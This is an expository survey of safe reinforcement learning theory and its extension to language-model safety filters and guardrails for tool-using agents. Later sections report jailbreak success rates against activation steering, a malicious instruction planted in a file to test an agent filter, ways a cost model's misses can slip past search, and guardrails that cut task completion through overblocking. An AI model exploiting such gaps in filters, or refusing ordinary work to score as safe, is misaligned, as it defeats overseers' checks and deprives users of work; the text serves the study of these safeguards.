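*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) assumes only that every state has some safe action, which the agent has to find. The agent can't avoid some violations while it learns, so the paper bounds the total violation. This total is the sum of each step's excess over the cost limit, and safe steps don't reduce it. If the cost is 1 above the limit in 50 steps and 1 below it in another 50, the total violation is 50, although the average cost is exactly at the limit.

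Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, takes the opposite approach to the one above and treats an action as safe until measurements show otherwise. It subtracts a penalty for estimated violations from the estimated reward, and the weight of this penalty grows with each episode. Early exploration is therefore aggressive, and the agent finds the dangerous actions quickly. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds after K episodes are:

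- regret of √(d³H⁴K), which is the bound of Amani and colleagues without the factor κ;
- total violation of H√(dK) if the cost is linear in the features;
- total violation of Hγ_K√K if the cost fits a *kernel*.

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. The third bound requires the cost to vary smoothly with this similarity, which is a much looser condition than linearity. The *information gain* γ_K is the most that K measurements can reveal about such a cost function. If the kernel treats similar pairs as closely related, γ_K grows slowly. If it treats every pair as unrelated, as in the corridor of closed doors, each new pair adds as much information as the last, so γ_K can grow in proportion to K and the bound is useless.

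Wei and colleagues also prove that in some environments any algorithm's total violation grows at least as fast as √(HK). So no algorithm can improve on √K growth in the worst case, although a better dependence on d and H may be possible.

The bound can still be weak. Wei and colleagues tested LSVI-AE on a slippery 10 × 10 grid with hazards, using 1,000 episodes of 15 steps. They gave each combination of square and action its own feature, so d = 400. Ignoring constants, the violation bound is 15 × √(400 × 1,000) ≈ 9,500 for an agent that takes only 15,000 steps. If four features were enough to describe the task, the bound would be about 950. In the experiment, LSVI-AE earned about as much reward as an algorithm that ignores safety, with much lower cost.

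### Learning which states lead to danger

In the setting of Wei and colleagues, the agent can always escape danger by choosing the right action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) allows for states where no action is enough, such as when a car is too close to a wall to avoid hitting it. The paper assumes a finite number of states S and actions A, a fixed cost limit for each state, and a starting state from which some policy avoids all unsafe states for the H steps of an episode.

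Their algorithm, SUCBVI, learns the cost of each state and which states can follow each action. Before each episode, it runs elimination on this partial map and avoids every state from which it can't rule out danger. At first the map contains no transitions and no known dangers, so the agent considers everything safe. Its total violation is at most

√(ST) + S²AH²,

again up to constants and logarithmic factors, where T = HK is the total number of steps. The first term comes from errors in the estimated costs. The second comes from surprises, in which an action leads to a state that it has never led to before. A surprise can happen at most once for each combination of state, action, next state and time step, which gives S²AH combinations. Each surprise can cause at most H units of violation in the rest of the episode.

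With 100 states, four actions and 15 steps, the second term is 9 million. If each action can lead to only three different states, the same counting argument gives 270,000, which is still large compared with the number of steps in most experiments.

The first term stops growing if every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a margin C, because the agent can then identify each one from a limited number of measurements. The total violation is then at most S/C + S²AH², however long the agent runs. In general, Xiong and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose expected regret is at most HK/24 in every environment must have a violation of order √(ST) in some environment. An agent could avoid a violation of that order only by giving up a substantial share of the reward in some environment.

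| Result | What the agent knows in advance | Total violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | Linear features, and a safe action in each state | 0 | κ√(d³H³T) |
| Wei and colleagues, linear cost | Linear features | H√(dK) | √(d³H⁴K) |
| Wei and colleagues, kernel cost | Linear features for reward and transitions, and a kernel for cost | Hγ_K√K | √(d³H⁴K) |
| Xiong and colleagues | The list of states, and a viable starting state | √(ST) + S²AH² | √(H³SAT) |

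All of these bounds hold with high probability. The last regret bound is from the abstract of Xiong and colleagues' paper, but their theorem has H² instead of H³.

### Rules with no end date

The results so far concern episodes of H steps, but a ban on failure usually applies indefinitely. Designers often write such rules in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which describes sequences of events using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, LTL can express the rule "never enter state q".

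Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when an agent can learn to follow such a rule with a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy satisfies the rule with a probability within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. They prove that a rule is learnable in this sense exactly when some fixed number of steps always settles whether an episode satisfies it. An agent can therefore learn "avoid q for 100 steps" with this guarantee, but not "never enter q", which could be violated at any later step.

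Their counterexample is a pair of environments with three states, g, h and q. The agent starts in g and has two actions. Once it enters h or q, it cannot leave.

| Action in g | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | To h with probability p, otherwise stay in g | To q with probability p, otherwise stay in g |
| a₂ | To q with probability p, otherwise stay in g | To h with probability p, otherwise stay in g |

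In the first environment, always choosing a₁ is certain to avoid q, while always choosing a₂ is certain to lead to q eventually. In the second environment it is the other way round. An agent that has never left g can't tell which environment it is in.

After N samples, the chance of never having left g is at least (1 − p)^N. A policy learned from such data can be close to optimal in only one of the two environments, so in one of them the learner is wrong at least half the time. The probability of a wrong result is therefore at least ½(1 − p)^N. To keep it below δ, the learner needs

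N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples if p = 0.1, 1,609 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p = 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment. The result holds even though the learner may restart as often as it likes and enter q during training.

Yang and colleagues also ran several existing LTL algorithms on this example. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed far more samples to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time.

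Elimination has the same difficulty, because no finite number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible. An action that has been harmless a million times may still cause a failure once in ten million tries.

If an episode ends after a fixed number of steps, very rare transitions have little effect on the result. If p is one in a million, the wrong action enters q within 100 steps with a probability of only about 0.01%. Discounting has a similar effect. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for entering q, the expected discounted penalty for always choosing the wrong action is only about 0.0001. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) generalises this positive result. Roughly, an objective is computably continuous if the agent can work out how much of an episode it must see to know the score to any desired accuracy. Discounted reward has this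 property, but "never enter q" doesn't, because an episode can avoid q for a million steps and still enter it later.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), published at about the same time, also proves that no PAC algorithm exists for safety rules. In its example environment, one action keeps the agent safe forever. Lowering two transition probabilities from 1 to 1 − δ, for any δ above zero, makes the other action the best one, even though it is certain to break the rule in the original environment. A tiny error in the learned model can therefore lead the agent to choose a policy that always fails over one that is perfectly safe.

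### Assumptions that make endless rules learnable

Yang and colleagues sort the ways around their theorem by which requirement they relax:

- *Know the smallest transition probability.* If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, the agent can try an action 459 times. If the action never leads to q, the agent can conclude with 99% confidence that it never will, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01.
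- *Know how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state.* This also limits how long a rare event can stay hidden.
- *Accept the best available guarantee.* The algorithm reports how close to optimal its policy is, but in the worst case it can report only that the policy may be as bad as possible.
- *Change the rule.* The designer can set an end date or use a discounted version.

The first two need facts that designers seldom have. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026), PAC guarantees for LTL still depend on such quantities, which are typically unknown. For a robot, knowing the smallest probability is also a strong assumption, because it rules out all rarer accidents.

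### What safe demonstrations can reveal

An agent can learn constraints from an expert's demonstrations instead of from measured costs. *Inverse constraint learning* does this by looking for rewarding behaviour that the expert avoided while acting safely. For example, if drivers always go round a patch of ground when the direct route would be faster, the patch is probably dangerous.

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner can't tell from such demonstrations whether the constraint is the failure set F or its backward reachable tube B, the states from which failure can no longer be ruled out. Their lemma states that, for any objective, such as reaching a goal quickly, the best policies that never enter F are exactly the best policies that never enter B.

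The proof shows that both bans allow the same policies:

1. Suppose a policy never enters F. If it had any chance of entering B, it would then have some chance of entering F, because no policy can rule out failure from a state in B. So it never enters B either.
2. Suppose a policy never enters B. Since B contains F, it never enters F.

The two bans allow the same policies, so they have the same optimal policies for any objective. An expert who only avoids hitting a wall behaves exactly like one who also avoids being too close to the wall to brake, and more demonstrations or tasks don't reveal which ban the expert follows. The same argument applies to any set that contains F and lies within B, so safe behaviour is consistent with all of these constraints. A recording of a crash would help, because it shows states in which failure is certain but hasn't happened yet.

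Inverse constraint learning has to return one of these sets, and Qadri and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions it returns the largest. A common version of the method alternates between training policies to maximise reward under the current constraint and updating the constraint to penalise states that these policies visit more than the expert does. In the first round there is no constraint, so the trained policy visits every state with some probability. If the expert visits every viable state with some probability, the only states it never visits are those in the tube, and the method forbids exactly these.

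The second condition is hard to meet. An expert who performs only one task leaves many safe states unvisited, and the method can wrongly classify them as dangerous. Demonstrations of many different tasks reduce this error.

### The agile car and the sluggish car

Qadri and colleagues tested this on agile and sluggish versions of a simulated car that has to drive round a circular obstacle of radius 1 while disturbances push it at speeds of up to 0.6 in each direction. The agile car can change its speed by up to 1.5 from a base of 0.6, and the sluggish one by up to 0.7. The agile car can therefore reverse at 0.9, fast enough to back away from the obstacle against a direct push, while the sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1. The agile car can also turn about twice as fast.

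For each car, they trained experts on about 200 start-goal pairs and inferred a constraint from the demonstrations. They also computed the true tubes on a grid of 8 million points. Each learned constraint looked similar to the corresponding tube, and the sluggish car had both the larger tube and the larger learned constraint. The agile car's tube is almost the same as the obstacle, which may explain why earlier researchers, who mostly used agile systems, believed that the method recovers the failure set.

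This result comes from one small simulated system, and the learned constraints contained errors. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to parts of the state space that the experts rarely visited. They limited the tasks to about 200 because the method trains a full reinforcement learning agent for each one.

### Why a learned constraint may not transfer

The tube depends on the machine's dynamics, so the learned constraint does too. Suppose the expert drives a truck that brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second the truck needs 100 metres to stop, so the learned constraint forbids driving at that speed within 100 metres of an obstacle. A sports car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs only 25 metres, so under the truck's constraint it would have to keep four times the necessary distance.

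A constraint learned from an agile system does not cause this problem when applied to a sluggish one. If the constraint is close to the failure set, a designer can treat it as the failure set and compute the sluggish system's own tube from it. This second step is necessary because the sluggish system may be unable to avoid failure from a state just outside the learned constraint.

Qadri and colleagues also argue that a constraint learned from a moderately agile system makes a sluggish one overcautious, but this contradicts their lemma. The moderate system's tube contains the failure set and lies inside the sluggish system's tube, so forbidding the moderate system's tube leaves the sluggish system with the same policies as forbidding only the failure set. A correctly learned constraint makes a system overcautious only if that system could have avoided failure from some of the forbidden states.

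They suggest that constraints might transfer better if the method learned them on features that don't depend on the system's dynamics, instead of on the raw state. For example, a constraint that depends only on the distance to the obstacle, and not on speed, can't forbid "50 metres away at 20 metres per second" without also forbidding "50 metres away at walking pace". The truck's driver can approach slowly to any distance, so the demonstrations cover all distances and only the collision remains forbidden. The sports car can then use this constraint without being overly cautious. Here a coarser representation is better for the constraint, although the policy still needs to know the speed.

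The suggestion works only if the expert can show that every harmless value of the feature is safe, and the new system can match the expert's behaviour on those features. If the truck could never slow down, its driver would have to keep away from obstacles altogether, and the learned constraint would again be too large.

Qadri and colleagues also propose collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. Each learned constraint is a tube that contains the failure set, so their overlap contains it too. Adding more agile machines shrinks this overlap towards the failure set. They haven't tested either idea.

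### Learning constraints without unsafe data

Many inverse methods also train on behaviour that may break the constraint, by exploring or by using recordings of unsafe policies. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe expert demonstrations and a known reward function. Its method, CF-KKT, first learns a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and uses the model to predict the results.

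If the expert is optimal, any changed sequence that would have earned more than the expert's must break the constraint. Otherwise, following the changed sequence and then continuing in the best safe way would give a safe trajectory that earns more than the expert's. The comparison counts the reward after the changed sequence as well as during it, and assigns a value of minus infinity to endings with no safe continuation.

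CF-KKT trains a neural network to give these imagined sequences a high constraint value. The training also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. Roughly, they imply that if the expert could have received more reward by changing an action slightly, a constraint must have ruled out that change.

Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings of policies that may break the constraint. They planned routes with each learned constraint in four simulated mazes with unknown obstacles. The table shows the share of time steps the robot spent inside an actual obstacle.

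| Maze | Planner with the true map | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Disk | 0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 20.9% | 9.3% |

Even the planner with the true map cut some corners. CF-KKT's results varied a lot between training runs, especially in the first two mazes.

In five simulated robot tasks, CF-KKT learned its constraint from 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps of worse behaviour to learn from. CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97%. On a four-legged robot with a blocked region, violations fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000 steps, and the average return rose from 2,265 to 2,449. On some other tasks, the robot was safer but had a lower average return.

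The maze results don't show whether CF-KKT learned the failure set or the tube, because Zhang and colleagues compared the learned and true obstacles only for a robot at rest. Such a robot can stay where it is, so the two sets are the same at zero speed. The argument about higher-reward sequences also doesn't show which step broke the constraint. CF-KKT raises the average constraint value over the whole sequence, so it may also mark the states on the way into an obstacle as unsafe.

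CF-KKT relies on assumptions about the expert and the model instead of unsafe data. If the expert takes a long route out of habit, a faster safe route looks like a violation, and the method learns to forbid it. The learned dynamics may also be wrong away from the demonstrations, where the method uses them to identify unsafe behaviour. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on the model as a limitation, along with the need for a known reward and settings tuned to each environment.

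## Do these results hold for language models?

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, treat this as a Markov decision process in which the language model is the policy. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text.

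This process is simpler than a robot's because the agent sees the whole text and knows exactly what each action does to it. But it has too many states for any algorithm to run elimination over them. Llama 3 models choose from 128,256 tokens, so there are more than 10⁵¹ possible texts of ten tokens. Every practical method therefore needs a representation that treats many texts alike. This can be the model's *activations* (the numbers its layers compute from the text) or the input to a separate filter.

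Whether the text counts as the ground state depends on the harm. When a response is harmful because of its wording, as an insult is, the text contains everything that matters. But if an agent's purchase empties a bank account, the ground state includes the balance, and the text is only an observation of that state.

### A safety budget for each response

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, include the remaining budget from Sauté RL in the state, alongside the text. A separate cost model scores the response as it grows, and these costs reduce a budget that starts at 10. They prove that Sauté RL's guarantee of safety with probability one carries over to generated text under the same conditions.

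The proof also covers policies that take activations as input instead of text, provided the activations determine each token's cost and the next activations. This is the model-irrelevance condition from the section on merging. The activations do determine the next activations, because the network computes them from the stored ones and the new token. It is an assumption that they also determine the cost, because the cost comes from a different network.

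Their algorithm, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It samples many 32-token continuations, keeps the best quarter, and repeats until the responses are complete. A smaller network, the critic, reads the activations and predicts whether the budget will last and how helpful the finished response will be. The table shows results on test prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Alpaca-7B, unlike Beaver-7B-v3, had no safety training. Each search method sampled 128 candidates at a time.

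| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Alpaca: reward | Beaver: within budget | Beaver: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.5% | 6.2 | 75.9% | 5.8 |
| Search with a fixed penalty on cost | 50.2% | 6.6 | 87.4% | 8.6 |
| Search with the remaining budget | 58.9% | 8.3 | 97.4% | 10.3 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.8 | 100% | 10.3 |

On Alpaca, the fixed penalty gave a lower average cost than tracking the remaining budget (−1.0 against 0.6) but left more responses over the limit. This reflects the difference between bounding an average and bounding every episode. Adding the budget to methods that pick one token at a time did not help, because the budget has no effect until it runs out, and then it is too late to recover. Sauté RL had a similar problem with the robot hand. Looking ahead solves this problem, but InferenceGuard, which does so, took 71 seconds per response on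 Alpaca, compared with 1.1 seconds for the model alone.

The theorem doesn't cover the search, which examines only a sample of responses, and 9% of Alpaca's responses still exceeded the budget. The theorem also assumes that costs are never negative, but the average cost on Beaver was −2.9. If negative costs count towards the total, a response can exceed the budget and then return below it.

The largest gap is between the cost model's scores and actual harm. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so "100%" means that it scored every response as within the budget. Searching can also make the cost model's mistakes more likely to affect the output. If 1% of candidates are harmful responses that the cost model misses, a batch of 128 has a 72% chance of containing at least one, and the search will choose it if it looks the most helpful. Ji and colleagues did not measure this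 effect, and they leave attempts to trick the model to future work.

### Constraints on activations

Chen and colleagues' method, SaP (short for Safety Polytope), learns a safe region in the space of activations. They take texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe, record the model's activations at the last token, and pass them through a small extra layer to get features f. They then learn a set of linear limits and count a text as safe if φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every limit k, so the safe region is a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides. While the model writes, SaP checks the activations before each token. If they lie outside the polytope, SaP looks for the smallest change that would move them inside and lets the model continue from there.

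The idea comes from constrained MDPs, where a random mixture of safe policies is also safe because its expected cost is a weighted average of theirs. A few known safe policies therefore define a region of safe ones. Applying this to activations is an analogy, since the midpoint between the activations of two safe texts need not correspond to a safe text, or to any text.

The evidence for SaP is therefore experimental. Chen and colleagues trained it on examples from the three most effective of nine methods of provoking harmful responses, then tested it against all nine.

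| Model | Attacks that succeeded without SaP | With SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% |

The models' accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. But under many attacks the steered responses made no sense, especially with Ministral, so an attack can fail without the model giving a useful reply. Chen and colleagues give no formal guarantee.

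An ordinary neural classifier recognised unsafe texts more accurately than the polytope on Llama2 (97.3% against 91.2%), but it worked less well for steering. This is possibly because a classifier only has to be right about activations that real texts produce, while steering may move them outside that range. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) also keeps the model's weights frozen, so the polytope cannot capture any distinction that the activations lack.

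SaP learns from labels on complete sentences but applies its limits to unfinished ones. Its polytope may therefore mark only the failure set and miss texts that are harmless so far but already likely to end harmfully. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) addresses this with a safety value function on the model's activations. If the value is above a threshold, the method leaves the activations unchanged. Otherwise it tries small changes to them and applies the one with the highest value.

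### When the failure happens outside the text

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines failure by outcomes in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget. The language model receives a text description of the world, and its latent state summarises recent descriptions and actions. Pandya and colleagues note that one latent state can match several world states, and that the latent state is then safe only if failure can be avoided from all of them, as with a belief support. For simplicity, their method assumes that each latent state matches a single world state.

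ReGuard is a filter built from a Llama model with one billion parameters, trained on the discounted safety Bellman equation in a simulator. Each token counts as an action, but the safety margin changes only after the complete multi-token action takes effect. The same network evaluates other models' actions and generates replacements.

In one simulation, the model steers a car past two obstacles based on a text description of the car's position, heading and distances to the obstacles. The table compares controllers that choose every action themselves.

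| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training method, with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, with text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The text describes everything the car needs to know, so ReGuard's remaining gap probably comes from learning. ReGuard was also overconfident, since it flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery later failed.

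The experiments also show why refusing to act is a poor general remedy. A filter that could only stop the agent had the lowest failure rate when it guarded other models, but only because the simulation ended whenever the filter stopped the agent, whereas a real car would keep moving.

In a shopping task, the agent had to bring a cart below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts and its base model from five, but eight carts are too few to show much. In a third task, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model, and raised the share of safe trips from 45% to 64%. ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering action, so this task tested how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could recognise danger. Pandya and colleagues list the need for a reliable simulator as a limitation and give no formal guarantee.

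A designer without a simulator can ask a language model to predict the consequences of each action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four agents, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.7-Flash. In digital office tasks, letting the predictions block actions raised all four agents' scores for following the safety rules by 3 to 10 points out of 100. Task completion fell for three of them, and the agents used 6.3 times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for only one agent.

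Several predictors missed many more dangers when forecasting more than one step ahead, which is when accurate predictions are most useful for a filter. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the predictions for one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, its safety score rose from 85 to 90 but its completion score fell from 82 to 14. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

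### Filters for agents that use tools

Many rules for software agents depend on earlier steps, such as "get a person's approval before sending anything outside the company". *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that neither prompting nor access restrictions can enforce such a rule, so the filter must check the steps already taken. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that a filter that can only allow or block actions can enforce a rule exactly when every violation shows up after finitely many steps and the filter can determine from its observations whether the rule still holds. Randomising doesn't let the filter enforce more rules, just as a coin flip doesn't help at the two junctions.

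*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) reduces the agent's whole transcript to a few yes-or-no facts. In its simulated file system, these are whether the agent is in a protected directory, may write there, has confirmation, and has already issued a destructive command. The method uses logs of past runs to estimate how each tool call changes these facts, with a margin for error. A filter then forbids enough calls to keep the worst-case probability of irreversible harm at or below 5% over ten calls. With 95% confidence over the logs, this bound holds for any language model behind the filter, so an operator can replace the model without recomputing the bound.

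The logs came from a careful agent and contained no harm. A filter based on the observed frequencies assigned zero probability to dangers missing from the logs, and an adversary caused harm in every run. Baheri and Wei's filter uses worst-case estimates for calls that are rare in the logs, so it blocked the dangerous calls while forbidding only 4.2% of the combinations of state and call.

They tested the filter with a scripted agent and six versions of small Qwen2.5 models, and hid a malicious instruction in a file in about a quarter of the episodes. Without the filter, 0 to 85% of episodes were unsafe, depending on the controller. With it, none of 1,050 episodes was unsafe. One model completed more tasks with the filter (39%, up from 3%), because when the filter blocked its call, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

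The guarantee needs three things from the designer:

- *The facts must be sufficient.* Together with the next call, they must determine the probabilities of the next facts. When Baheri and Wei deleted the confirmation fact, a statistical test found a problem in four of the seven cases it could check. With all the facts it found none in 15, but such a test can't prove that nothing is missing.
- *The list of possible outcomes must be complete* for every tool call.
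- *Stopping must always be safe*, which is reasonable for a file system but not for a moving car.

A small error in the first condition can loosen the bound considerably. If the probabilities can differ by η between transcripts with the same facts, the bound grows by up to Tη/2 over T calls. The largest difference measured with all the facts was 0.08, which would add up to 0.4 over ten calls, eight times the 5% limit. That difference was within the range expected from chance, so the true difference may be zero, but the 5% bound depends on it being zero.

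*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds the accumulated cost to an agent's state, so that all tool calls share one budget. Before each call, the method samples several possible results and averages their costs, giving the worst ones more weight. The call goes ahead only if this average fits within the remaining budget. The costs come from fixed rules and a language model's judgement. With Llama3-70B, the success rate of attacks through the agent's prompt fell from 88% to 44%, and that of attacks through data the agent reads fell from 46% to 14%. When nobody attacked it, the agent completed slightly more tasks than before. The check covers only the next call, so it can approve a harmless call after which every option has a high cost.

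*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) observes that a filter can block a wrong booking but can't force the agent to make the right one, so the remaining failures are omissions.

### Facts that the text leaves out

Suppose two people send a language model the same message, asking whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. One of them takes a blood thinner, which makes ibuprofen risky, but the message doesn't mention it. The model and any filter that reads only the text must treat the two people alike. This is the same estimation gap as with the camera that can't measure the wax's temperature.

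The merging test is whether one reply is safe for both people. Answering "yes" fails this test, but asking what other medicines they take passes it. If they know and report their medicines correctly, their answers also put the two conversations in different cells. This follows from the definition of an expressible policy, but none of the language model experiments described here measured how often missing facts of this kind lead to harm.

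An agent with tools can often look up the missing fact. For example, it can check whether another copy exists before deleting a backup. But it can also lose facts it once had. If a task's text grows longer than the model can read at once, the model may lose an approval given at the start, and an approved task will look the same as an unapproved one. A filter that stores the approval separately, as Baheri and Wei's does, can still distinguish the two.
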